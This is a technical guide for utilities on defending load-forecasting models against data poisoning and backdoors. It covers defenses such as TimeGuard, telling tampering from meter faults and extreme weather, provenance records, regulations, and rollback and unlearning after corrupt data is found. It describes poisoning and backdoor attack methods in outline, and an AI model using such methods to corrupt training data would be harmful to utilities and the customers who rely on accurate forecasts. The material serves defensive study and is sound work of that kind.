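Outlier removal works poorly when false records look ordinary. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, studied an attack on image classifiers that builds false examples by blending genuine ones. These examples lie close to the average of a class, so an outlier detector would miss them, but they are also unusually close to each other. Two defenses based on these traits identified the false images perfectly on both test datasets. Gulciftci and Gursoy designed the defenses for this one attack, though, and a check for excessive similarity could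 flag the many harmless near-copies in grid data, such as the estimates a utility uses to fill gaps in meter readings.

*TimeGuard* uses a similar clue against backdoors in forecasting models. The study first adapted thirteen defenses designed for classifiers. Three are the checks on live inputs described earlier, and the other ten work before, during or after training. The study measured these ten by the triggered error, which is the miss distance used for the attacks. A defense succeeds when this error is high, because the forecast then no longer follows the attacker's shape.

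A large triggered error means that the forecast is far from the attacker's target, but not necessarily that it is close to the true load. Suppose the true load is 800 MW and the attacker wants a forecast of 500 MW. A backdoored model that forecasts 510 MW has a triggered error of 10 MW, and a repaired model that forecasts 790 MW has an error of 290 MW. A broken model that forecasts 1,200 MW would score best, with an error of 700 MW. The study therefore also measures the error on clean inputs, which would reveal a model that is broken in general. A utility should also measure the gap between the triggered forecast and the true load.

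Three filters meant to remove poisoned samples before training achieved very little. On traffic data poisoned with the BackTime attack, the triggered error was 14.2 without a defense and between 14.0 and 15.2 with the filters. The attack had altered only 30% of the series, so a filter that scores all the series in a time window together averages the signs of poisoning with mostly genuine data. For a utility with ten feeders, this would be like averaging the abnormality of three falsified feeders with that of seven genuine ones.

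Defenses that use training error to find poisoned samples also failed, because the model soon fitted the poisoned windows as closely as the clean ones. Fine-tuning, which continues training on clean data, raised the triggered error to 18.2. PDB, the best existing defense, raised it to 22.4 by planting a harmless backdoor during training to counter the attacker's. Both fine-tuning and PDB need data that the utility already knows is clean.

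TimeGuard doesn't need clean data. It evaluates each series separately and starts training on a small pool of windows that pass two tests. The first test uses a model that reconstructs the past from the future, because the attacker's pattern only has to work forward in time. The second favors windows that differ from their nearest neighbors, because poisoned windows closely resemble each other. As training continues, TimeGuard gradually enlarges the pool to at most half of the data.

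| Defense, under BackTime | Traffic: clean error | Traffic: triggered error | Transformer: clean error | Transformer: triggered error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 14.2 | 1.11 | 0.81 |
| PDB | 19.0 | 22.4 | 1.27 | 1.42 |
| TimeGuard | 18.0 | 39.3 | 1.27 | 1.44 |

Averaged over three attacks on traffic data, TimeGuard's triggered error was 1.96 times PDB's, and its clean error stayed within 5% of the undefended model's. When the researchers changed it to evaluate whole windows instead of separate series, its triggered error under BackTime fell to 14.9, almost the same as with no defense. This is good evidence that the filters failed because they evaluated all the series together.

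The results on the electrical dataset, which holds readings from a power transformer, matter more to a utility but are weaker. Under BackTime, TimeGuard barely beat PDB and raised the clean error by 14%. Under a simpler attack with a fixed random trigger, its triggered error was more than double PDB's, and it raised the clean error by 8%. Its main advantage on this dataset is that it needs no clean data to start with.

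TimeGuard also did fairly well against an attacker who knew how it worked and tried to make the poisoned windows less alike. On traffic data, its triggered error was 30.6 instead of 39.3. Training took about 1.6 times as long as usual, which would rarely matter for a model that a utility retrains once a month.

### What cleaning can delete

Heat waves, outages and new loads look unusual, so cleaning can remove records from the periods when a utility most needs a good forecast. Suppose the load rises by 20 MW per degree up to 30°C but by 30 MW per degree above that, because more customers switch on air conditioning. The true load at 35°C is 1,350 MW. If the history contains only a few such hours, a straight line fitted to the rest predicts 1,300 MW, and a trimmed fit may discard the genuine readings because they are 50 MW too high. If it does, the next forecast for 35°C will be 50 MW too low,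 a larger error than the 36 MW the attacker caused in the worked example.

Robust fitting can have the same effect without deleting anything. If a new data center adds 100 MW to a steady load, its first three months make up about 8% of a three-year history. A model that forecasts the median and has no variable for the new customer will stay 100 MW too low until the new level fills more than half of the history, which takes about 18 months. Subtracting the data center's metered load and forecasting it separately avoids the problem.

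It is reasonable to remove blackout hours from the training data, because a model that forecasts normal demand shouldn't learn that customers wanted no power during them. But demand can rise above normal for a while after the power returns, as heaters and refrigerators all restart together. If the cleaning routine removes that period too, the model can't learn to forecast it.

A search found no study that measured how many such events a cleaning method removed from a load history. Yue's false-alarm rates are the closest substitute. At a rate of 3%, the method would flag about 260 good hours a year, three times the number in the hottest 1% of the year. The slides don't show which hours it flagged, so it's unclear from them whether losing those hours would affect peak forecasts.

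### An order of work

Staff should start with corrections that don't depend on statistics. If the market operator's data show a different load for an hour, they can find out which value is right instead of using a model to judge whether the hour looks odd. They should work on a copy of the table and flag suspect records without deleting them, so that they can reverse every decision.

Next, staff fit the same model by least squares and by least absolute deviations and compare the forecasts by temperature, season and hour. If the forecasts differ by 5 MW on most days but by 40 MW on hot afternoons, the records from hot afternoons are worth checking. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data are clean, because a small bias in every record shifts both fits equally. Staff then run any detectors they have and judge each series separately, because a combined score can hide a problem in a few feeders.

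Before removing anything, they count the flagged hours by the conditions in which they occurred. The table shows a hypothetical year.

| Hours | Number in the year | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8,760 | 263 | 3% |
| Hottest 1% | 88 | 35 | 40% |
| Coldest 1% | 88 | 18 | 20% |
| First day after major outages | 48 | 24 | 50% |

This routine would delete 40% of the hottest hours, even though it flags only 3% of hours overall. Staff should check those 35 hot hours individually against meters or the feeder measurement. They can check a random sample of the other flagged hours to estimate how much good data would be deleted. If 45 of 60 sampled hours match an independent source, about three-quarters of those flagged hours are probably genuine.

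They also need to know what the routine misses. They can plant changes of known size in another copy, as in the exposure test, and count how many the routine finds. If it finds 95% of the planted changes that are 30% in size but only a third of those that are 5%, the utility still has to rely on its independent comparisons to find small biases.

Finally, staff train one model on the full history and another on the cleaned one, then test both on a checked year that was not used to train either. They report the error for peak hours separately. They can also test the cleaned model on the flagged hours that turned out to be genuine, since it was not trained on them. If cleaning reduces the overall error from 5.4% to 5.2% but raises the error in the hottest hours from 6% to 9%, the utility should put the verified hot hours back and train again.

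## Telling deliberate poisoning from meter faults, outages and extreme weather

A cleaning routine can flag an unusual load reading without identifying the cause, and what staff should do next depends on that cause. They can correct readings from a faulty meter and leave readings from a heat wave unchanged. But if someone falsified the readings, that person may also have altered other records that nobody has flagged.

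### How innocent causes look in a load history

| Cause | What the history shows |
|---|---|
| Stuck meter or sensor | Exactly the same value for hours or days |
| Drifting sensor | An error that grows slowly in one direction |
| Wrong scaling factor | Every reading off by the same ratio, starting at an installation or repair |
| Clock error | The right daily shape at the wrong time |
| Communication gap | Missing values, zeros or straight lines, sometimes replaced later by real readings |
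| Outage | Zeros on all the meters behind one switch, then a rebound above normal |
| Rotating blackout | Drops to zero that move from one feeder to the next |
| Heat wave or cold snap | High loads across a whole region, in step with the weather |
| Pandemic restrictions | Lower load from offices and shops, higher daytime load in homes |
| New solar panels | Lower midday load, mainly on sunny days |
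| Electric cars | Repeated blocks of several kilowatts, often overnight |
| New data center | A large, lasting increase at one substation |

Clock errors can look like falsification because they make the recorded load too high in some hours and too low in others. Suppose every reading in a load history is stamped one hour late. If the true load rises by 50 MW an hour in the morning and falls by 50 MW an hour in the evening, the recorded load is 50 MW too low in the morning and 50 MW too high in the evening. Moving the whole series back by an hour removes both errors, but it would not correct hours that someone had altered separately.

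Sensor drift is harder to distinguish from gradual poisoning. A sensor that loses 0.2% a month reads about 2.4% low after a year, and an attacker could lower the readings at the same rate. A technician can test the sensor against a calibrated instrument. If the sensor is accurate, the error probably arose later, in transit or in the archive. If it reads low, the cause could be either wear or tampering.

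Some faults reduce a solar array's output without leaving an alarm in the log. Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis* that a short circuit between two lines of an array may draw too little current in weak sunlight to blow the protective fuse.

A single real event can also cause many flags. Madabhushi and Dewri found that household anomaly detectors predicted too much consumption after a sudden surge, which led to more false alarms. Staff should therefore check whether a run of flags after a spike comes from abnormal readings or only from the detector's reaction to the spike.

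### The Texas storm of February 2021

During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, grid operators cut off so many customers that the recorded load fell far below what people wanted to use. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), a presentation by the US energy regulator, reports that the cuts ordered in ERCOT's area lasted nearly three days and peaked at 20,000 MW.

The highest hourly demand recorded during the February 2021 Texas storm was 69,215 MWh, according to EIA's *Generators in Texas meet electric demand, avoid widespread outages* (2022). Ava Community Energy's *Impact of ERCOT February Extreme Weather Event* (2021), a presentation from a California electricity supplier, puts the forecast peak at 75,000 MW and attributes the difference to power cuts. The recorded peak was about 8% below the forecast, and recorded demand was probably much further below what customers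 wanted to use when the cuts were at their worst. A load forecaster trained on these hours could learn that demand falls in extreme cold and forecast too little in the next storm.

A check on monthly totals would not have revealed the February 2021 blackouts. ERCOT (2021) reported that energy generation that month was 3.8% higher than a year earlier.

Official logs explain the drop but are too imprecise to correct the data for it. One entry in Secure the Grid's *TRE Region OE 417 Data for February 2021* (2021), a copy of federal outage reports, dates the cuts from 1:23 a.m. on February 15 to 5:30 a.m. on February 19 and lists the lost megawatts and number of customers as unknown. That is about 100 hours, over a day longer than FERC's figure, so deleting the whole period could discard usable readings.

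The size of the cuts is also uncertain. Ava Community Energy gives a maximum of 16,500 MW instead of 20,000 MW. Neither figure covers everyone who lost power, because storm damage such as downed lines also caused outages (FERC and NERC, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas*, 2021). Adding the ordered cuts back to the recorded load therefore gives only a rough estimate of how much power customers wanted.

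Rotating blackouts are meant to be short, but some Texans had no power for as long as four days. A long run of zeros on one home's meter during that week is therefore weak evidence of tampering.

### Why most flagged meters have not been tampered with

When tampering is rare, even an accurate test mostly flags meters that have not been tampered with. A hypothetical utility has a million meters, of which 5,000 are faulty and 50 have been tampered with. Its first test flags 95% of the tampered meters, 90% of the faulty ones and 1% of the healthy ones. A second, independent test flags 80% of the tampered meters and 5% of all others. The table shows the expected numbers.

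| | Meters | Flagged by the first test | Flagged by both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 50 | 47.5 | 38 |
| Faulty | 5,000 | 4,500 | 225 |
| Healthy | 994,950 | 9,949.5 | 497.5 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 14,497 | 760.5 |
| Share tampered | 0.005% | 0.3% | 5% |

The calculation is easier to extend in terms of odds. If $T$ means that a meter has been tampered with and $F$ means that a test flags it, then

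$$\frac{P(T \mid F)}{P(\text{not } T \mid F)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not } T)} \times \frac{P(F \mid T)}{P(F \mid \text{not } T)}.$$

After the first test, the odds that a flagged meter has been tampered with are about 1 to 304. The second test is 16 times as likely to flag a tampered meter as an untampered one, so the odds for a meter flagged by both tests are 1 to 19, a probability of 5%. A third independent test of the same quality would raise the probability to about 46%, but all three tests would flag only about 30 of the 50 tampered meters.

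The result depends heavily on the two tests being independent. If the second test uses the same readings as the first, a faulty meter that failed the first is likely to fail again. If the second test flags half of those faulty meters instead of 5%, only 1.4% of the meters that fail both tests have been tampered with.

Published results have the same problem. Banerjee and colleagues altered 500 of 2,075,259 measurements and reported a false alarm rate of 0.25%, which amounts to nearly 5,200 false alarms. Even if their method found all 500 altered values, only about 9% of its flags would be correct.

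A cluster of flags is more informative than a single flag. In the hypothetical example, the first test flags about 1.4% of all meters, so a feeder with 200 meters should have about three flags. If it has 40, they probably share a cause, which could be an intruder, a faulty software update or a mistake in the list of the feeder's meters.

### Evidence that separates the causes

The feeder comparison described earlier can show whether a drop in meter readings is real. If the flow into the feeder doesn't fall too, and losses and network connections haven't changed, some of the readings are probably false.

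Staff then need to find the false meters. *A Novel Combined Data-Driven Approach for Electricity Theft Detection* compares each customer's readings with the energy missing from the whole area. A meter that records half of what passes through it hides an amount equal to its reading, so the missing energy rises and falls with that meter's readings. In a real theft case from Shenzhen, China, the paper shows that the missing energy and the customer's readings were highly correlated. The method may fail if someone replaces the readings with random numbers. A wrong scaling factor would produce the same correlation as theft, so the method can locate a false meter without showing why it is false.

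Comparing a meter with its neighbors can help distinguish poisoning from outages and extreme weather. An outage affects everyone behind the same switch, and a heat wave affects most homes with air conditioning. If one home's load falls by half on a hot afternoon while its neighbors' loads rise, neither explains the drop, though the residents may be on vacation. When load is unusual across a whole region, an independent temperature record can confirm that the weather was extreme.

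Many meters also record events, such as a loss of power, an opened cover or a change of settings. In their work on locating tampered meters, Tang and colleagues combine the chances $Q_m$ of different types of alarm in a given period:

$$P = 1 - \prod_m (1-Q_m).$$

If a meter's monthly chances of raising three types of alarm are 1%, 2% and 0.5%, and the alarms occur independently, the chance $P$ that it raises at least one is about 3.5%. Tang and colleagues call $P$ the "attacking probability", but it includes alarms from any cause. At that rate, a utility with a million meters would have about 35,000 meters with alarms every month. Alarms are more useful when staff compare them with work orders. For example, an opened cover is routine if a technician was there that day, but needs an explanation otherwise.

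Timing helps distinguish poisoning from accidental faults when retraining is rare. If a utility retrains once a year, only about 2% of randomly timed faults begin in the last week before retraining. But if 5,000 meters fail during the year, about 96 accidental faults will still begin in that week. With monthly retraining, every fault begins within about a month of the next retraining, so its timing is much weaker evidence. The arrival time stored with each value can then be more useful than the measurement time.

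Finally, staff can check whether the changes push the model in one direction that would be useful to an attacker. As the earlier load example showed, the same number of changes shifts a hot-weather forecast much further if they all fall on hot days. Staff can make the same number of changes, of the same size, on random dates and refit the model, repeating this 1,000 times. If only five runs move the forecast as far as the suspicious records do, chance is an unlikely explanation for the dates of the changes.

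Innocent events can also bias the data in the direction an attacker would choose. The Texas blackouts lowered the recorded load during extreme cold, and an attacker who wanted winter forecasts to be too low would do the same. The direction of a change is good evidence of intent only after staff have ruled out innocent causes that would push the model the same way.

The strongest evidence of intent usually comes from outside the readings, such as an edit with no work order, a login from an unfamiliar computer or a gap in the audit log. Ahsan and colleagues say that teams of industry analysts now combine such evidence with physical measurements slowly and by hand. Their partly automated method traces how a measurement passed through the software that controls small generators and batteries, then compares the logs with patterns typical of faults and attacks. They tested it on five cases, which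 are too few to estimate an error rate. One of the cases explores how the method can reach the wrong conclusion.

### Studies that try to separate attacks from faults

Other researchers train models to recognize attacks automatically. The studies below concern attacks on live measurements or communications rather than falsified training data, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a utility could diagnose poisoning.

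Several studies use data from a small test grid built by Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. *Cyber-Physical Anomaly Detection in IoT-Enabled Smart Grids Using Machine Learning* (2026) reports 55,663 attack samples and 22,714 samples of natural events. A model that labeled every sample an attack would be right for 71% of them, although nearly every disturbance on a real grid has an innocent cause.

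The way researchers divide this data also makes their models look better than they are. Neighboring rows are often nearly identical, so a random division puts near-copies in both the training and test sets. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* found that 45.8% of test rows had a near-copy in the training data. Keeping whole files out of training sharply lowered the same model's score, and the model labeled most natural events as attacks.

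Rashid, Hira and colleagues (2026) also held out whole files in *Stop Early, Stay Simple*. They tested whether their models could distinguish normal operation, faults or maintenance, and three kinds of attack. They then ran a similar test with six categories on recordings from a digital substation at TU Delft, a Dutch university.

Hoque, Sharif and colleagues tested the effect of leakage between training and test data more systematically in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026). They evaluated a model that distinguished normal operation from five kinds of attack, first with shuffled data and then by training it on earlier data and testing it on later data.

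The table gives macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 scores of all the categories. A perfect score is 1.

| Study and data | Categories | Shuffled data | Files, recordings or later periods held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning*, test grid | 2 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Rashid and colleagues, test grid | 5 | Not reported | 0.44 |
| Rashid and colleagues, substation | 6 | Not reported | 0.93 |
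| Hoque and colleagues, paired network and physical data | 6 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

Random guessing scores about 0.50 in the first row, so 0.59 is poor. Scores in different rows are not directly comparable because the categories differ. Each score also combines all kinds of error, so it doesn't show how often a model classified a fault as an attack.

Rashid and colleagues suggest that their score on the test grid may be low partly because its false data attacks were designed to imitate genuine faults. The substation result looks much more encouraging, but network traffic alone was enough to score 0.87. A load history normally contains no network traffic, so a utility can't expect similar accuracy from stored readings.

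Hoque and colleagues' score fell further, to 0.80, when they trained on the first three-quarters of each recording and tested on the last quarter. They acknowledge a serious weakness in even their stricter tests. Each category came from a separate recording, so the model could have learned to recognize the recording instead of the attack. The data also had no category for faults, so the study can't show whether the model would mistake a broken sensor for an attack.

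Their results on traffic from real and virtual substations are more useful for judging error rates. The detector found 87% of replay attacks, in which an attacker resends old messages, and 98% of attacks that blocked reports. For the three kinds of attack that altered values, it found only 11% to 35%. It read only the outer part of each message, which doesn't contain the measured value. This weakness matters because many poisoning attacks leave only a false value in the archive. The detector also flagged 2.4% of normal two-minute periods, or about six false alarms in an eight-hour shift.

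In a separate simulation, Hoque and colleagues made the false values grow slowly. At the slowest rate on a 14-bus network, a test for sudden changes over time caught 10% of the attacks, while a test that compared measurements across the network caught all of them. On a 118-bus network, the tests caught 14% and 48%. These results support comparing a suspicious series with other measurements as well as with its own past, although a drifting sensor might also fail the comparison across the network.

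*Transformer is All You Need* (2026) covers faults and attacks that occur together. Its simulated data has 18 categories, and the researchers placed one attack immediately after a fault, while the grid was still oscillating. They note that protective equipment would normally isolate such a fault before an attack developed. Still, an innocent cause may explain only part of an event.

### An order for investigating suspicious records

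Before correcting anything, staff should copy the suspicious records and the relevant logs, along with the values from before validation, estimation and editing. They should also download the readings and events still stored in the meters, because the meters will eventually overwrite them. If an insider might be responsible, someone outside the team that edits the archive should hold the copies.

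Next, staff look for an innocent explanation and test whether it accounts for the timing, location and size of the change. An outage from 2 to 4 p.m. explains two hours of zeros but not a week of readings that are 5% too low. The explanation also needs support from a source that the suspect couldn't alter. Rashid and colleagues showed how misleading one corrupted source can be. When they erased the first source their substation model selected as evidence, its score fell from 0.77 to 0.40. A maintenance log is also weak evidence if the same account can edit both the log and the readings.

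Staff then train the model with and without the suspicious records to measure their effect. They should test all the unexplained records together as well as in smaller groups, since many small changes can add up. They should look first at the hours when an error would be most expensive.

Unexplained records that shift a forecast beyond what operators can tolerate should go to the utility's security team. Any unauthorized edit should go there too, even if it seems to have no effect, because a backdoor may do nothing until someone presents the trigger. Confirmed meter faults can go to the maintenance team. Treating all 14,497 flags in the hypothetical example as possible crimes would leave little time to investigate the few actual crimes.

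The investigation may not finish before the next retraining. Staff may therefore need to quarantine suspicious records before they know the cause, keeping them out of training without deleting them. Staff can put back any records that later prove genuine, and any that prove false will not have reached the new model.

Quarantining suspicious records may remove genuine extremes that the model needs. Suppose a model forecasts 1,300 MW for a 35°C day when trained without the suspicious records and 1,264 MW when trained with them. Until staff know which forecast is right, the operator can schedule for 1,300 MW and pay for 36 MW that may not be needed. If the difference is too large to cover this way, the utility can keep using its previous model, provided that model never trained on the suspicious records. Every quarantine should also have a review date. Otherwise a record from a real cold snap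 could stay out of training for years because nobody finished checking it.

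## Keeping provenance records and repairing a model after bad data is found

A utility that quarantines suspicious data can fall back on an older model only if it knows that model was not trained on the data. A provenance record can show this because it lists where data came from, who changed it and which models the utility trained on it.

### What to record

The table shows a provenance record for a hypothetical training table.

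| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | Stored meter readings, grouped by feeder |
| Times | Measured up to May 31, extracted June 1, with an arrival time for each reading |
| Version | June 1 extract, which replaces the March 1 extract |
| Transformations | Script 14 added up the readings by hour and matched them to airport temperatures |
| Edit flags | 3.1% estimated, 0.2% entered by hand |
| Responsible | The extract program, run from the forecasting team's account |
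| Hash | The fingerprint of the finished file |
| Models trained | Feeder forecaster 9, regional forecaster 4, theft detector 6 |

The training program should fill in the last entry automatically, because staff may forget to. It should also save the code, settings and random seed so that someone else can repeat the training.

Keeping a separate provenance record for every reading would be impractical, because 500,000 meters reporting every half-hour produce 24 million readings a day. One record per feeder per day is more manageable, as long as each reading keeps its own edit flag.

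Metering databases already hold some of this information, for example in the audit trails that AEMO requires. A forecasting team has to extend those records to its own tables and models.

### What hashing and signing can prove

A single hash for a three-year history can show that something changed but not where. If the utility hashes each feeder and month separately, a mismatch narrows the search to one month on one feeder.

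Someone who can edit the data may also be able to replace its hash. A hash chain makes this harder. If $r_k$ is the $k$th entry in the log and $H$ is the hash function, the entry's hash is

$$h_k = H(h_{k-1}, r_k).$$

Each log entry's hash depends on the one before it, so changing entry 50 changes hash 50 and every later hash. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate these hashes to hide the change. The utility can make this detectable by sending the latest hash to an outside auditor every day.

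A digital signature identifies the key that someone used to approve a file. The signer calculates it from the file's hash and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from US and allied security agencies, recommends a signed, append-only database in which each person signs the changes they make. If the database fails its check before a training run, staff should stop the run and audit the data.

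Hashing or signing a file does not prove that its readings were true at the time. An employee with a valid key can sign a false correction, although the signature shows whose key was used.

A hash can also change for harmless reasons. Exporting the same readings with one more decimal place produces a different hash, so the utility needs a fixed file format.

### What the law requires

North America's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards are mandatory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. They cover access to important computer systems and risks from suppliers, and in a few years they will also cover monitoring of traffic inside protected networks.

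The standards protect the bulk grid, mainly large power plants and high-voltage lines. They generally cover a computer system only if its failure or misuse could harm that grid within 15 minutes. A training archive will rarely meet this test, because false records do no harm until someone trains a model on them. A data historian inside a control center's protected network can benefit from that network's defenses, but a copy on the business network may get little protection from the standards.

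Most customers' meters are outside the standards too. NERC's network monitoring standard, *CIP-015-1*, exempts distribution companies' equipment unless it is on a short list. It also exempts companies that have no high-impact systems and no medium-impact systems with routable connections to outside networks.

FERC approved this standard, CIP-015-1, on June 26, 2025, according to NERC's *Project 2025-02 Internal Network Security Monitoring Standard Revision*. Brooks writes in *NERC CIP-015-1 Is Approved* that it takes effect on October 1, 2028. Many companies will have two more years to comply, according to Inside Privacy's *FERC Finalizes New Internal Network Security Monitoring Requirements for Bulk Electric Systems*.

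The first version of NERC's CIP-015 standard covers only traffic inside the protected perimeter. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that FERC was concerned that intruders could take over the access-control systems outside that perimeter and then enter as trusted traffic. NERC's board adopted a broader version on June 17, 2026, according to IESO's *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026), and Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* reports that FERC has approved it. Monitoring under the broader version may still miss an administrator who enters a false correction from their usual computer, because the network traffic would look normal.

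The European Union's AI Act sets accuracy and security requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which the European Commission publishes on its *Article 15* page. These systems must be suitably accurate and as resilient as possible to errors. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. If a model keeps learning in service, its developer must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The article does not set a maximum poisoning rate or require a specific test.

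These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives December 2, 2027 as the new start date for AI in critical infrastructure. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the supporting technical standards, on quality management.

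Many grid models may not be subject to these duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit the high-risk category to safety components used by companies that a member state has formally identified as critical. The category excludes demand forecasting, because other systems handle safety, but includes anomaly detectors that support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns.

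The boundary is unclear in some cases. The European Commission's online list of examples also describes an anomaly detector whose findings a human operator checks, which the Commission considers to have no direct safety function. The list also excludes a forecaster of grid imbalances, while acknowledging that its errors could affect grid stability. Under this reading, whether a utility protects its load forecaster against poisoning would not affect its compliance with Article 15. The guidelines are not law, and the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

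### What official guidance recommends

The joint guidance on data security is voluntary. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), an announcement from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, only encourages infrastructure operators to review it. Its advice on provenance and signatures suits a utility well, but three other recommendations need care:

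- **Telling drift from attack.** The NSA and its partners consider slow changes more likely to be natural drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. On a grid, a wrong scaling factor causes an abrupt change with no attacker, while a patient attacker can raise an anomaly detector's threshold a little every month.
- **Adding clean data.** The agencies suggest outnumbering the poisoned examples, if there are only a few. This helps against an ordinary bias, but in the earlier example of a backdoor tied to a status code, ten more years of genuine records would have changed nothing.
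- **Discarding suspicious data.** They advise against storing suspicious data from outside suppliers. A utility should quarantine such data instead, so that investigators can still examine it.

In December 2025, CISA and other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to keep training data within their organization's control and to find out how vendors access and use it. Contracts should require vendors to disclose the AI features in their products and let the operator disable some of them. Operators should also be able to return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control, so they need staff who still know how to run the process without AI.

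NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks is also voluntary. A utility can use its definitions in a contract, for example to specify which kinds of poisoning a vendor must test for, but the taxonomy doesn't set a passing score.

### Tracing one corrupt feeder

In the following example, staff discover on July 15 that someone multiplied the stored readings of every meter on feeder 12 by 0.9. The change covers the 79 days from March 3 to May 20. Feeder 12 carries about 10 MW of a regional load of 1,000 MW.

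Staff first list everything made directly from the false readings, then everything made from those items, and continue until they find nothing new.

| Item | How the false readings reached it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates for May 27 | The meter system averaged May 6, 13 and 20 | 10% too low |
| June 1 load table | It contains the readings and the estimates | 80 false days |
| Feeder forecaster 9 | It learned from the table's last 60 days | 50 of the 60 days are false |
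| Regional forecaster 4 | It learned from three years of the table | Total load is 0.1% too low on 80 days |
| Theft detector 6 | It uses unexplained losses on each feeder | Feeder 12's losses are much too high |
| Battery scheduler 2 | It learned from feeder forecaster 9's output | It inherits the forecaster's errors |
| Fault locator 3 | It uses only voltage and current recordings | None |

A search by date alone would miss the estimates for May 27, because the falsification had stopped a week earlier. It would also miss the battery scheduler, which never received a meter reading.

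The trace also shows that feeder forecaster 9 needs urgent repair, because it learned from loads that were about 8% too low on average. The regional forecaster learned from the same false readings, but they changed its average training load by less than 0.01%, so it can wait for its next scheduled retraining.

Staff also trace the edit to the account that made it and list everything else that account changed. If the account altered another feeder's data in January, the March 1 load table is no longer safe either. Without provenance records, staff would have to suspect every model trained since March 3.

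### Rolling back, correcting and retraining

Staff first roll back to an earlier model to limit the damage while they do the slower work. Feeder forecaster 8 was trained on the March 1 table, which does not contain the false readings. Staff check its hash and restore it with its original settings and data preparation script. They also check its live inputs, because even a clean model will forecast too little load if last week's recorded loads are 10% too low.

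An older model has drawbacks, such as not accounting for solar panels that customers installed in the spring. If no clean version exists, the utility can temporarily use a simple regression or manual forecasts. Saman Zonouz, a researcher quoted in Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026), argues that the aim should be a grid that keeps operating safely when an AI system fails.

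Next, staff correct the data. If every reading was multiplied by exactly 0.9, dividing by 0.9 restores it, so a stored 1.8 kWh becomes 2.0 kWh. They check this against a sample of meters that still hold the original readings and repeat the feeder comparison. They keep readings they can't restore out of training. They save each correction as a new record and must recalculate the estimates for May 27 from the corrected days.

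Staff should then retrain the forecaster from scratch or from version 8. Continuing from version 9 might leave some of the damage, as happened when researchers tried to erase the BadTime backdoor with clean data. Staff should also review any settings, such as alarm thresholds, that they chose using the false data.

When one model learns from another, the model it learns from has to be retrained first. Retraining the battery scheduler has to wait until the new feeder forecaster has passed its tests and produced a corrected set of past forecasts.

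### Approving the new version

Staff test the new forecaster, version 10, on a trusted reference set that includes very hot and very cold days. They compare it with version 8 and with a simple benchmark, and set the passing limits before they see the results. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Test | Version 8 | Version 10 | Simple benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, all hours | 5.6% | 5.2% | 7.9% |
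| Average error, hottest 1% of hours | 6.5% | 6.3% | 9.8% |
| Average signed error, hottest 1% of hours | +0.3% | −2.4% | +0.5% |

Version 10 is the most accurate, but its forecasts are 2.4% too low in the hottest hours, while version 8 has almost no bias in those hours. Staff should find out why before approving version 10. There may be more false data on hot days, or the cleaning may have removed genuine peaks.

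If the new version passes, it runs beside the old one for a while without influencing operations. This can reveal problems with live inputs that a stored reference set would miss, but it is a weak test for small biases. With the 5% daily spread assumed earlier, a bias of 2.4% would take about 17 hot days to detect. A trial in July also doesn't test how the model performs in winter.

Someone who neither edited the data nor trained the model should give the final approval. The utility then keeps version 8, with its training table and code, at least until version 10 has been through a summer and a winter. If investigators have found a backdoor's trigger, they should also add it to inputs for version 10 and confirm that the false answer no longer appears.

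### Removing records without full retraining

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen records from a trained model without training it again on everything else. For a least-squares line, this is simple and exact. The slope depends on the training data only through five totals:

$$b = \frac{n\sum xy - \sum x \sum y}{n\sum x^2 - \left(\sum x\right)^2}.$$

In the earlier load example, ten of the 50 loads recorded at 30°C were 1,080 MW instead of 1,200 MW. To make the model unlearn those ten records, staff subtract the records' contribution from each total.

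| Total | With the false records | Contribution of the ten | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| $\sum x$ | 2,500 | 300 | 2,200 |
| $\sum x^2$ | 65,000 | 9,000 | 56,000 |
| $\sum y$ | 108,800 | 10,800 | 98,000 |
| $\sum xy$ | 2,764,000 | 324,000 | 2,440,000 |

The slope rises from 17.6 to 20 MW per degree, and the forecast for 35°C rises from 1,264 back to 1,300 MW. The program does not have to reread the other 90 records.

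Staff can't simply subtract a bad record's effect from a trained neural network. One solution is to divide the training data into ten parts, train a separate model on each and average their answers. When staff remove a record, they retrain only the model that used it. But ten false records scattered at random would affect six or seven of the ten models on average. If the utility keeps all of a feeder's records in the same part, a corrupt feeder affects only one model, though each model then learns from fewer feeders.

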